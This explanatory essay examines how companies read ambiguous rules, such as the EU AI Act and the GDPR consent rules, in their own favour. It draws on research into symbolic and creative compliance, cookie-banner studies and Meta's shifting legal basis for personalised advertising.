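# How companies interpret ambiguous AI rules in their own favor during early compliance

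## Why new rules leave companies to decide what they mean

Companies often have to interpret a new rule on artificial intelligence (AI) before any regulator or court has done so. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is a small example. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as large language models) to document the models they release. On Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, some model owners have stated in their models' descriptions that the Act does not apply because the models are not general-purpose. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports these statements from a set of more than 1,500 public records that mention the Act. The researchers sorted the records into categories drawn up in advance and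 had to add one for these claims.

Some of the owners may well be right, since a model built for one narrow task falls outside the definition. But they decided for themselves whether their models fit it, and a different answer would have meant more work for them.

A company facing a new rule must decide whether the rule, or a stricter category within it, covers its product (self-classification), what the rule requires, and whether it has complied (self-assessment). According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act leaves all three decisions to the provider in most cases, including the classification of the system's risk. No authority approves an AI system before it goes on the market, and the Act requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances.

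The three decisions are worth separating because they leave outsiders with different evidence. A company that reads a duty narrowly still produces something they can criticize, which might be a thin audit or a short policy. A company that decides the rule does not cover it may produce nothing, and outsiders then cannot tell whether it judged correctly or broke the rule. This situation, known as null compliance, arose under New York City's law on hiring algorithms. In any of the three decisions, a company can adopt a favorable reading, which is an interpretation of unclear wording that lowers the company's own burden, whether or not the company sincerely believes it.

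### Why the meaning is unclear at first

Some of the uncertainty comes from the way legislators write laws. Doreen McBarnet, a socio-legal scholar who studied tax avoidance and creative accounting, lists the ordinary causes in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001): lobbying and compromise shape the text, nobody can foresee every case, and drafters make mistakes. The AI Act's scope is unclear in places. It covers "AI systems" but leaves out software that follows rules written entirely by people, and many products combine the two. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) note in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that the Act also exempts some systems released under free and open-source licenses without defining exactly what counts as one.

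Older laws have similar gaps, but decades of practice have filled many of them. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) compares the AI Act with the EU's medical device regulation. Both sort products into risk classes, but the device rules build on an earlier directive and a long record of decisions, while the AI Act has little precedent.

Guidance and enforcement also tend to arrive after the duties they concern. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, a year after their duties began, and the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Regulators may also lack the skills that a new kind of rule requires. In the late 1990s the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to write their own food-safety plans. According to *Management-Based Regulation*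 (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), its inspectors were on site continuously but could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

Court rulings come last, and McBarnet argues that until a court has ruled, nobody can say whether a disputed arrangement is legal. Regulators have reasons to delay a ruling, because a defeat would encourage others to copy the winning argument, and even a victory gives companies a written judgment to search for new loopholes.

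Ambiguous rules confuse honest people. Schnitzer and colleagues built a web-based tool that turns the AI Act's risk categories into a series of questions, and 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff tried it. In the first round, 11 of them classified a real AI project of their own while researchers watched. The other 67 worked alone. Participants had trouble with the Act's legal definitions and scope, and plain explanations and worked examples helped them. A wrong classification is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. However, the participants were individual practitioners using a research tool, and a company's legal department with a financial stake in the answer may reason differently.

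### What companies do with the room

The sociologist Lauren Edelman drew on the history of American civil rights law to develop the best-known account of how organizations respond to ambiguous laws. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employment discrimination on grounds such as race and sex but did not clearly define "discrimination". Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, an episode on Edelman's work, explains that employers therefore had to work out what the term meant and measure their own compliance. They created visible structures such as equal-opportunity offices, antidiscrimination policies and grievance procedures, but many of these changed little. An office might have no authority over managers, or a policy might exist on paper while hiring went on as before. This is symbolic compliance, in which organizations adopt the visible forms of compliance but change little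 of the conduct that the law is meant to regulate.

This can happen without any scheming. Employers copied one another, and a grievance procedure came to look like a normal part of a law-abiding firm. Some of these measures also have real effects. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) cites research showing that hiring and promotion goals raised the number of women and minorities in management where someone held the employer to them, while diversity training and networking programs did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's last major book on the subject, describes when symbolic measures work as a question that is still open.

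Edelman also argued that judges gradually come to accept companies' own practices as evidence of compliance, so regulated companies help write the standard by which courts later judge them. She called this legal endogeneity. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the idea in *When organizations rule*, using 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, where a judge treated a policy or procedure as a sign of nondiscrimination without examining whether it worked. In the district courts, deference appeared in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s.

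*Leopold v. Baccarat*, a New York case from 2000, is an extreme example of this. An employee alleged that her supervisor had harassed her, and the employer pointed to its complaints procedure. The procedure required her to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not protect her against retaliation. The court acknowledged these objections but ruled for the employer, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

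Krieger and colleagues measured how deference relates to who wins. In their statistical model, each structure that a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. The drop was only slightly larger, about 70 percent, when the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate. The study could not establish that deference caused the rulings, since a judge who had already decided for the employer might cite the policy as a justification. But two results suggest that this does not fully explain the association. It was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees, and it persisted in a type of motion where judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favor.

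If something similar happens with AI rules, the audits and safety policies that companies settle on in the first years may become the standard for what is adequate. The evidence comes from one field of American law and stops in 1999. But Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motive. A judge deciding whether an AI developer had tested its model carefully enough would be in a similar position.

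McBarnet describes a more deliberate practice, creative compliance, in which a company arranges its affairs to satisfy the letter of a law while defeating the policy behind it. One of her main examples is the "orphan subsidiary", common in Britain in the 1980s. Company law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its accounts. The law defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled the composition of the board. So a parent would take exactly half the shares and let its bank take the rest. Each appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had twice as many votes as the bank's. The parent controlled the company, but the company met neither part of the definition, so its liabilities stayed out of the parent's accounts. Parliament then adopted a broader definition based on actual control, and companies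 turned to evenly split joint ventures, claiming that neither partner was in control.

In this example the wording was clear, and its precision made the device possible. McBarnet thinks rigid definitions are especially easy to work around, and that broad principles can make companies more careful because they don't know what the regulator will act against. The chairman of Britain's accounting standards board compared his new principles-based regime to a cross-eyed javelin thrower who keeps the crowd on the edge of its seats. Vague wording therefore helps companies mainly when they come to believe the regulator won't act.

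Yew and colleagues apply this line of thought to the AI Act under the name "avoision", an older term for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. For a strategy to qualify, it must comply with the letter of the Act, run against its intent and make economic sense for the company. They sort the strategies into three tiers, according to how much of the Act the company escapes:

- **Scope.** The company argues that the Act does not cover its product at all. It might place a person between the software's output and the final decision, then claim that the product lacks the autonomy that the Act's definition of an AI system mentions. People tend to rely too heavily on such advice, so the risk may be much the same.
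- **Exemptions.** The company accepts that it makes AI but claims an exception. It might present commercial work as scientific research, which the Act exempts. As a precedent Yew and colleagues point to Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from international whaling rules.
- **Categories.** The company accepts that the Act applies but places its product in a category with lighter duties. A product for schools could fall into the high-risk category, which carries the heaviest duties short of a ban. The company might instead offer it as a general-purpose model that happens to have uses in education.

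These are hypotheses about what companies could do. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 there was little documentation of avoision under the Act, and they rely largely on precedents from other fields. The taxonomy is therefore most useful as a list of places to look for avoision.

### The case for leaving companies discretion

A legislator may have good reasons to leave these decisions to companies. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish three points at which a government can intervene. It can prescribe the technology or steps a firm must use, set a result the firm must achieve, or require the firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them, which they call management-based regulation. Prescribing the technology works when firms are alike and their methods stable, and setting a result works when the government can measure it cheaply. Neither works well where firms differ widely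 and results are hard to measure, and in those cases the people who know most about the risks are inside the firms.

Food safety fits that description. Inspectors could not see or smell bacteria on carcasses, and laboratory results could come back after perishable meat had shipped. American regulators therefore required meat and poultry plants to have safety plans but left much of the content to the plants. Each plant had to map its process, identify the hazards at every step, choose the points where it could control them, set a limit for each point, and record what it did when a reading exceeded the limit. Frontier safety frameworks, in which AI developers publish how they will test for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find them, have a similar structure.

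After the program began, the prevalence of *Salmonella* in the meat the Department of Agriculture sampled fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Illnesses from the seven foodborne bacteria that American health authorities track fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after comparisons do not control for other causes. Massachusetts credited a similar planning law with part of a large fall in toxic emissions, but several neighboring states without such a law also did better than the national average.

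Compliance with the planning duties was poor. When the Department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, of which 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. Coglianese and Lazer argue that a firm gains little by writing down a hazard that inspectors would not find on their own, particularly one that is expensive to fix. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such approaches can bring real improvements, but not ones reliable enough to be society's main form of protection.

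Supporters and critics of discretion therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Coglianese and Lazer defend letting firms choose how to comply when a regulator can read their records and inspect their plants. The meat plants could design their own controls, but they could not decide whether the rules applied to them. Coglianese and Lazer's argument gives much less support to a rule that also lets a company decide, without outside review, whether it is covered and whether it has complied.

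### When a narrow reading pays

A simple model shows why outside review matters so much. Suppose a company can save an amount S by reading a rule narrowly. Let p be the chance that a regulator or court examines the reading, q the chance that it then rejects the reading, and F the penalty that follows. The expected penalty is p × q × F, so for a company that cares only about expected cost, the narrow reading pays when

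S > p × q × F.

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which is a plausible value for S. The other numbers here are illustrative. If q is 0.5 and F is €5 million, the expected penalty once someone examines the reading is €2.5 million. Dividing €400,000 by €2.5 million gives a break-even p of 16 percent. If the company thinks an examination is less likely than that, the narrow reading is cheaper.

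| Illustrative case, with S = €400,000 | q | F | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rule | 1.0 | €5 million | 8% |
| Unclear rule | 0.5 | €5 million | 16% |
| Very unclear rule | 0.2 | €5 million | 40% |
| Unclear rule, lower penalty for good faith | 0.5 | €2 million | 40% |
| Very unclear rule, lower penalty for good faith | 0.2 | €2 million | 100% |

Ambiguity lowers q, because a regulator finds it harder to reject a reading the text can support. It can also lower F. McBarnet observes that a tax scheme may fail in court without anyone calling it fraud, because the taxpayer had at least an argument, and a company that can show good faith may likewise hope for a smaller fine. In the last row, the two effects together remove the deterrent, so even a company certain to be examined would on average lose nothing by trying the narrow reading. The chance of examination may also be low. McBarnet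 notes that many claims of compliance succeed because nobody contests them, and that Britain's accounting enforcement panel, ten years after its creation, had never used its strongest power against creative compliance.

The model leaves out several factors that favor compliance. A company can lose customers over a public accusation, whatever a court later decides. A company whose interpretation is rejected must usually comply anyway, and changing a finished product can cost more than building it correctly. If correction added €1 million to the €5 million penalty in the base case, the break-even p would drop from 16 to about 13 percent. Lawyers are also often more averse to risk than the model assumes, and may advise a client to comply with a rule that probably does not apply. They can cite the maximum fines under the AI Act, which are up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue. The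 model can help explain companies' incentives, but it cannot show that any company made this calculation.

### Telling confusion from self-interest

Companies can misread a rule honestly, so the direction of many mistakes is better evidence of motive than any single mistake. If companies are merely confused, some should miss duties that apply to them and others should take on duties that do not. If they are following their own interest, their mistakes should mostly lower their burden. Suppose ten companies misread a rule independently and nine of the mistakes lower the company's burden. If both kinds of mistake were equally likely, a split at least that favorable to the companies would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time.

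Companies' errors in reading a rule are seldom easy to count in real cases, because someone has to know the correct reading first, and in the first years of a rule there may be no authoritative one. The known errors are also a skewed sample, because regulators and journalists look for companies that did too little, and hardly anyone complains about a company that did too much. Companies that share a law firm or a template can repeat one honest mistake many times, which makes the pattern of self-serving readings look stronger than it is.

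A more basic difficulty is that honest mistakes do not always fall evenly for and against the company. A company that has never heard of a duty will fail to perform it, which saves money even if no one intended it. Self-interest could explain the 42 meat plants with incomplete hazard analyses, but inexperienced staff could explain them just as well. Cautious lawyers create the opposite problem, since their extra compliance can hide self-interested readings elsewhere in the same group. People can also talk themselves into sincerely believing a convenient interpretation, so even a strongly lopsided pattern does not prove bad faith. Internal documents, testimony and a company's conduct after a regulator has corrected it are better guides to motive, where they exist, because they can show what the company knew.

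## Cookie banners after the GDPR

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep a login or a shopping basket working, while others let advertisers recognize the same person on many sites. Since a 2009 amendment, the EU's ePrivacy Directive has required websites to get consent before storing or reading any cookie that is not "strictly necessary" for the service the visitor wants. The directive takes its definition of consent from general data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made that definition stricter when it took effect in May 2018, and website owners had to decide what the new definition meant for the cookie banners they showed visitors.

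Companies' decisions about cookie banners are unusually easy to study because anyone can open a website and see how its owner has interpreted the rule. Researchers have therefore collected thousands of these interpretations.

### From legal wording to a banner

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Some consequences were clear from the start. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) points out that the GDPR's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, explicitly reject pre-ticked boxes. Joint guidelines from European regulators in 2018 also rejected implied consent, in which a site treats visitors who keep browsing as having agreed.

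"Freely given" was harder to interpret. It was unclear whether a site could turn away visitors who refused, a practice known as a cookie wall, or how easy refusing had to be. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, but contains no equally direct sentence about refusing it. A site could therefore argue that visitors had a free choice even if they could accept on the first screen but had to open "Settings" to refuse.

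To turn these words into a banner, a website owner had to make several decisions:

1. Decide which cookies are strictly necessary. These need no consent, so this is a form of self-classification.
2. Decide what counts as agreeing, which could be clicking a button, scrolling, or just opening the page.
3. Choose the buttons on the first screen. A site can show "Accept" and "Reject" side by side, or "Accept" next to a link to more settings.
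4. Decide whether the boxes on the settings screen start out ticked or empty.
5. Connect the answer to the site's software, so that tracking cookies wait for a yes and advertisers learn of a no.

At each step, website owners who earned money from advertising had a reason to prefer one option. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) found that a major US television network had classified Google's advertising and analytics cookies as necessary. A marketing website had declared all its cookies necessary, so visitors had no choices to make in its elaborate consent software. The GDPR allows companies to process personal data on six legal grounds, and other owners relied on a ground other than consent, as Meta did when it cited its contract with users.

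Many owners left some of these decisions to vendors of consent software. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) detected such software on 12 percent of the websites examined in 2018 and 40 percent in 2024, when three products had about 62 percent of the market. Thousands of site owners who had never studied the law could therefore adopt a vendor's interpretation of it by keeping the default settings.

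Degeling and colleagues installed 28 of these products on a test website. Many products supported banners that merely assumed consent, and these were easy to set up. Offering a real choice took more work, because the site had to hold back its cookies until the visitor answered. Browser security also prevented the site from deleting cookies set by another company, such as an advertiser, so a visitor who later withdrew consent depended on that company's cooperation.

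Some of the products followed a standard written by IAB Europe, the online advertising industry's association. By default, their banners listed every advertising company that took part in the standard, whether or not the site used that company. Only 2 of the 24 sites that Degeling and colleagues sampled had shortened the list. Nouwens and colleagues later found a similar pattern among British customers of the vendor QuantCast. The lower quartile, median and upper quartile were all 542 companies per banner, so at least half of these customers had apparently kept the same list.

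The vendors' software, however, allowed both compliant and noncompliant banners. Four of the five vendors that Nouwens and colleagues studied had at least a few customers whose banners met basic legal conditions. Setup tools for popular products even let website owners choose implied consent after telling the software to check whether a visitor was in the EU.

### What websites did in the first two years

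Degeling and colleagues monitored the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 EU countries, 6,579 in total. The share with a cookie notice rose from 46 percent in January 2018 to 62 percent at the end of May, and in Italy it rose from 21 to 67 percent. But the amount of tracking stayed about the same. The researchers identified only 37 sites that asked for explicit consent before setting cookies, so this looks like widespread symbolic compliance.

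Most of the new cookie notices gave visitors little choice. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), by Utz, Degeling and colleagues, examined a random sample of 1,000 notices from August 2018. On the first screen, 28 percent only told visitors that the site used cookies, 68 percent had a button to confirm but none to refuse, and about 4 percent offered a choice.

By September 2019, site owners had had more than a year to adjust to the GDPR. Nouwens and colleagues scanned the 10,000 most-visited websites in the UK, then still an EU member, and collected 680 banners made with the five leading consent products. They tested three minimum conditions: agreeing takes a deliberate act, refusing everything takes no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box starts out ticked. Only 11.8 percent of the sites met all three. About a third accepted some form of implied consent, 56 percent had pre-ticked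 boxes, and half had no "Reject all" button. Refusing was as easy as accepting on 12.6 percent of the sites. The program did not check colors, button sizes or whether the text was accurate, so 11.8 percent is best read as a maximum.

In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) examined the answer that the banner software stored, whereas the studies above examined what visitors saw. They searched 28,257 European websites and found 1,426 with banners based on IAB Europe's standard. On 141 of these, the software recorded consent before the visitor had made any choice. They ran closer tests on 560 sites in languages they spoke. Of these, 236 had banners with preselected options, 38 gave no way to refuse, and 27 recorded consent to everything after the visitor had refused.

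The researchers describe all of these as suspected violations, but some are clearer than others. In an interview on the CNIL's website, *Not every cookie banner respects the user's choice*, Santos acknowledged that the ePrivacy Directive may not spell out that consent must come first, although regulators' guidance does. But a refusal is not consent under any reading of "freely given". Some of the 27 cases might be software faults, which would show carelessness rather than a favorable reading of the rules.

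### What a banner's design was worth

Small changes to a banner could greatly change how many people agreed to cookies. Utz and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce website between November 2018 and March 2019. In one experiment, each visitor saw one of nine notices, which differed in the choices they offered and in whether the design pushed people to accept.

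Pre-ticked boxes had the largest effect. One notice let visitors choose among categories such as analytics and marketing. When the boxes were pre-ticked, 84 percent of the visitors who made an all-or-nothing choice accepted everything, compared with 0.2 percent when the boxes started out empty. In records provided by the consent vendor Cookiebot, covering about 3 million choices on 2,000 other websites, the corresponding figures were 99 and 6 percent. The size of the effect evidently depends on the site, but it was very large in both datasets.

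The evidence on hiding the reject button is weaker. Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that displayed consent pop-ups as they used the web. Removing "Reject all" from the first screen raised the share who accepted by 22 to 23 percentage points, and 93 percent of interactions never went beyond that screen. Most participants were young and university-educated, and the researchers had recruited them through a personal network and a university mailing list. In the German experiment, a notice with both "Accept" and "Decline" drew more acceptances than one with only an unhighlighted "Accept". The results may differ because visitors to the German site could ignore the notice, and many did, while the American participants kept seeing a pop-up until they answered it or had ignored it several times.

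In the previous section's model, the gain from a narrow reading, S, was the advertising income from visitors who would have refused cookies if the banner had made refusing easy. The chance of examination, p, was tiny for an ordinary website. Dimova and colleagues found 287 cookie cases in a public database of decisions from across Europe, while the GDPR covers millions of web services, so a small site could reasonably expect that no regulator would ever look at its banner.

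### How long the answers took

In October 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a pre-ticked box was not valid consent to cookies under the GDPR, and had not been valid under the previous law either. A German federation of consumer organizations had sued Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery and used such a box to ask entrants to accept cookies. Websites that relied on pre-ticked boxes had therefore been wrong about the law since before the GDPR took effect in 2018. The ruling came ten years after the EU introduced the consent requirement for cookies.

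The Planet49 judgment did not settle the rules for reject buttons, although one of the court's official advisers had written in the same case that accepting and refusing should "optically in particular, be presented on an equal footing". The UK regulator said in 2019 that a banner without a reject option was noncompliant. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published recommendations in 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to follow them.

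On December 31, 2021, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million (*Cookiescanner*, 2023) and Meta €60 million because their banners did not offer a reject button on the same screen as the accept button. Google announced a new banner in April 2022 and introduced it across the EU. In January 2023, a taskforce of European data protection authorities also supported a right to refuse cookies as easily as accept them, although some national authorities still disagreed about whether both buttons had to be on the same screen.

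The dispute over IAB Europe's standard, the Transparency and Consent Framework, took longer. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) notes that the framework is presented as a way to comply with the GDPR but comes from a group that represents the advertising sector. Using it on a website could publicly signal to regulators and customers that a company complies. In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority found that the framework violated the GDPR, held IAB Europe jointly responsible for the data it handled, and fined the association €250,000.

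IAB Europe appealed to a court in Brussels, which referred questions to the Court of Justice. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the coded record of a visitor's choices can be personal data and that IAB Europe can share legal responsibility for it. This responsibility does not automatically extend to what advertisers later do with the data, the court added. In May 2025 the Brussels court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds, but it reached most of the same conclusions itself and kept the fine. It limited IAB Europe's responsibility to the framework, excluding the advertising that follows.

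| Question | Answer | Time after May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Is continued browsing consent? | No (European regulators' guidelines, 2018) | Already available or nearly so |
| Is a box ticked in advance consent? | No (Court of Justice, October 2019) | 1 year 4 months |
| Must refusing be as easy as accepting? | Yes (CNIL sanctions, December 2021) | 3 years 7 months |
| Does IAB Europe's framework comply? | Not in the form the Belgian authority examined (Brussels court, May 2025) | About 7 years |
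| May a site turn away people who refuse? | National interpretations still differ | More than 8 years |

The answers in the table differ in authority. A CNIL decision binds the companies it names, guidelines give a regulator's opinion of the law, and a judgment of the Court of Justice settles the meaning of EU law for every member state. But none of the courts or regulators treated a practice as lawful because most of the industry had adopted it, in contrast to the deference that Edelman found among American judges.

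### What changed on the websites

Dimova and colleagues replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024 to see how cookie banners changed. They focused on 2,479 sites where they detected a banner throughout the period. The number of these sites offering both an accept and a reject option rose from 73 (3 percent) at the start to 760 (31 percent) six years later.

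This is a large improvement, but the researchers' program still detected no reject option on more than two-thirds of these banners. In comparing countries and vendors, the study counted a reject button on any screen, which is a more lenient test than the CNIL's. The archived copies were also incomplete, and in a manual check the method found only 53 percent of the banners that people could see, so the trend is more reliable than the exact level.

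Dimova and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nouwens and others that covered the 10,000 most popular sites in several countries and found that 15 percent of consent banners met minimum conditions. The figure for the UK in 2019 was 11.8 percent. The samples differ, so the gap of about three points may not be a real change. Even if it is, it gives little reason to think that most sites had begun to comply.

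The French data suggest that sanctions led some companies to add reject buttons. Dimova and colleagues saw adoption jump after the sanctions, with no comparable rise after the CNIL published its recommendations or after the grace period ended in March 2021. By March 2022, 16 percent more of the French sites had a reject button, and another 22 percent had added one by September. Only 81 French sites had a detectable banner throughout the study, so a few owners could shift these percentages noticeably. One of the study's authors also works at the CNIL, whose effectiveness the study was measuring.

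In the comparison across 23 countries, reject buttons tended to be more common where regulators had published guidelines, with a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation with the number of enforcement cases was weaker, at 0.42. Denmark had the highest share in 2024, at 61 percent, with 15 cases but no recorded fines. Slovakia reached 43 percent without any recorded cases or guidelines of its own, perhaps because companies there followed changes elsewhere. The correlation does not show that guidance caused the difference, because countries where people care more about privacy may have both more guidance and more careful companies. Guidance may also work mainly once companies believe a regulator will enforce it, which would fit the French sequence.

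Complaints from outside government also had an effect. In May 2021 the Austrian privacy group noyb challenged more than 500 websites that used software from the vendor OneTrust, contacting the owners before it filed formal complaints. According to Dimova and colleagues, noyb reported that 42 percent had corrected their problems by August. But noyb still filed 422 formal complaints that year, so many of the corrections were probably partial. It filed 226 more in 2022. Among all OneTrust banners in the study, the share with a reject option rose from 33 percent in March 2021 to 47 percent in December 2022. The CNIL also issued sanctions in this period, and banners were improving generally, so noyb can take credit for only part of the increase.

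Vendors seem to have contributed little to the improvement in banners. In 2024 a reject option appeared on 55 percent of Cookiebot's banners but only 13 percent of those made with a product called Cookies Consent. Among sites with no detected vendor, the share was 27 percent. Dimova and colleagues reasoned that if vendors had changed their defaults or stopped supporting noncompliant banners after the French sanctions, nearly all of a vendor's customers would have changed together. None of the major vendors showed this pattern. Banners improved at similar times on sites with and without vendors, which suggests that website owners made most of the changes. Regulators had usually pursued the owners, and a vendor that helps its customers collect more consents may find it easier to keep those customers.

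### Plans to change the cookie rules

In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed to move the cookie rules into the GDPR and require websites to obey a signal from the visitor's browser. People could then state their preference once instead of answering a banner on every site, and website owners would lose much of their freedom over how they ask for consent. Dimova and colleagues support such a signal for this reason.

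Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have removed the provision on binding browser settings from their version. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners") that this followed intensive lobbying. Advertising technology companies had also lobbied against such settings in the proposed ePrivacy Regulation, an earlier reform that never became law.

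The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that websites would still need consent for most cookies, but the text lists six exempt purposes. One is measuring the performance of ads matched to a page's content instead of the visitor's profile. After a visitor refuses, a site would have to wait at least four months before asking again. The closed list would leave less room for argument over which purposes are exempt, although website owners would presumably still decide for themselves which of their cookies fit it.

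None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before negotiations can start, which KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) forecasts for February 2027. Some critics would go further than either version. Klonick (2025), in *Ban Cookie Banners*, argues that banners tire people out and make surveillance seem normal without preventing it. If Klonick is right, even perfectly designed banners would protect people poorly, and legislators are partly at fault for relying on consent.

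### Confusion or self-interest

Website owners can fairly reply that regulators disagreed. By the end of 2020, regulators in only six of the 23 countries that Dimova and colleagues compared had published guidelines on cookie banners. Germany published its guidelines in 2022 and Belgium in 2023, and the study lists none for ten countries. Italy's 2021 guidelines stated that a visitor's first action on a site "may never consist in refusing such consent". Dimova and colleagues interpret this as advice against giving both options equal prominence, the opposite of the French position. An Italian owner who followed that advice in good faith could have a banner that France's regulator, the CNIL, would have punished.

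Small businesses had a further excuse, because many owners do not know which tracking tools their pages contain, and they trusted vendors that presented themselves as experts. Even British owners, whose regulator gave direct guidance on the reject button, received it only in 2019, the year Nouwens and colleagues examined their sites.

But uncertainty about the reject button cannot explain the other failures. The GDPR's recitals ruled out pre-ticked boxes, yet 56 percent of the British sites still had them 16 months after the regulation took effect. About a third of the sites still used implied consent, which European regulators had rejected in 2018. Some site owners may not have known about either point. The vendors whose products offered these settings can less plausibly claim ignorance, since they sold knowledge of the rules as part of their service.

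The mistakes also consistently favored consent. Among the 680 British sites, Nouwens and colleagues never found an "Accept all" button hidden on a later screen, while reject buttons were usually hidden or missing. Confusion alone would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided result. The result is still imperfect evidence of motive, because no sensible designer would hide the accept button by accident, and many sites had copied the same templates. The pattern fits a mixture of commercial interest and imitation better than it fits honest confusion or a deliberate plan by each owner.

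The case for good faith is weakest for the largest companies. Google and Meta had legal departments, and the CNIL had published its position in 2020 and given companies time to adjust. Google announced a new banner less than four months after the sanction, so the cause of the earlier delay was probably not technical. Both companies may still have believed that a second click was acceptable, and the law did not clearly exclude that view.

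## Meta's legal basis for advertising under the GDPR

Meta's dispute with European regulators over advertising was much larger than the one over its cookie banner. Ads brought in about 98 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 (Meta, 2026). Meta selects ads for each user based on what that person does on Facebook, Instagram and other companies' websites and apps. The GDPR requires a legal basis for this use of personal data. Since May 2018, Meta has relied first on its contract with users, then on its legitimate interests, and finally on users' consent.

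### What "necessary" could mean

Article 6(1) of the GDPR sets out the six legal grounds, at least one of which must apply:

- (a) the person has consented;
- (b) the processing is necessary to perform a contract with that person, or to take steps the person requests before entering one;
- (c) the processing is necessary to meet a legal obligation;
- (d) it is necessary to protect someone's vital interests;
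- (e) it is necessary for a task in the public interest;
- (f) it is necessary for the legitimate interests of the company or someone else, unless the person's own interests or rights outweigh them.

The GDPR does not rank its legal grounds for processing personal data, and the company chooses among them. Only consent, contract and legitimate interests could plausibly support advertising, and they give users different degrees of control. Users can withdraw consent. They can also object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop if the purpose is direct marketing. Under the contract ground, a user who dislikes the processing can only end the contract. Relying on contract was therefore the most favorable option for a company that wanted to show personalized ads to everyone.

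An online shop needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel, but what a free social network needs depends on how its contract with users is described. If Facebook has agreed to let people post and exchange messages, it can do so without studying their behavior for advertisers. Personalized ads become part of what it agreed to provide if the contract is for the personalized, ad-funded service described in its terms. But Facebook wrote those terms, so under this second description it could influence what counted as necessary.

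### From consent to contract

In April 2018 Meta, then called Facebook, updated its terms of service for the GDPR. According to the decision by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2022), existing users had to accept the new terms before May 25, when the regulation took effect, or stop using Facebook and delete their accounts. The terms promised a "personalized experience" and listed ads as part of it, alongside posts, stories and events.

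According to noyb, Facebook had relied on consent and relabeled it as a contract when the GDPR tightened the rules. SCL's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta Ireland nearly €400 million* (2023) reports that two complaints followed on May 25 itself, one for an Austrian user of Facebook and one for a Belgian user of Instagram. The Austrian complaint called the choice between accepting and leaving "forced consent" and objected that Facebook's data policy listed all six legal grounds without explaining which one covered which use of data.

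The complaints went to the Irish regulator because Meta has its European headquarters in Ireland. In cross-border cases, the regulator in the headquarters country investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. If they object and the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, issues a binding decision. The Irish regulator opened its inquiry in August 2018 and circulated its draft in October 2021.

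### Meta's argument and the Irish draft

In its draft decision, the Irish regulator accepted Meta's reading. Meta had argued that personalized advertising was the core of its service. Users paid no fee, and the terms told them they would see ads selected for them. Meta also argued that it could not provide Facebook under those terms without personalized ads.

The Irish regulator agreed that the comparison should be with this particular contract, not with social networks in general. It then applied questions from the Board's guidelines about the nature of the service, how the company promotes it and what an ordinary user would expect. It reasoned that, after so much public debate about Facebook's business, a reasonable user would know that personalized ads paid for the service.

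The Board also wrote in its guidelines that, as a general rule, advertising based on people's behavior is not necessary for a contract for online services. The Irish regulator answered that a general rule allows exceptions and that the guidelines did not bind it. It also thought that a data protection authority should not decide what makes a contract impossible to perform.

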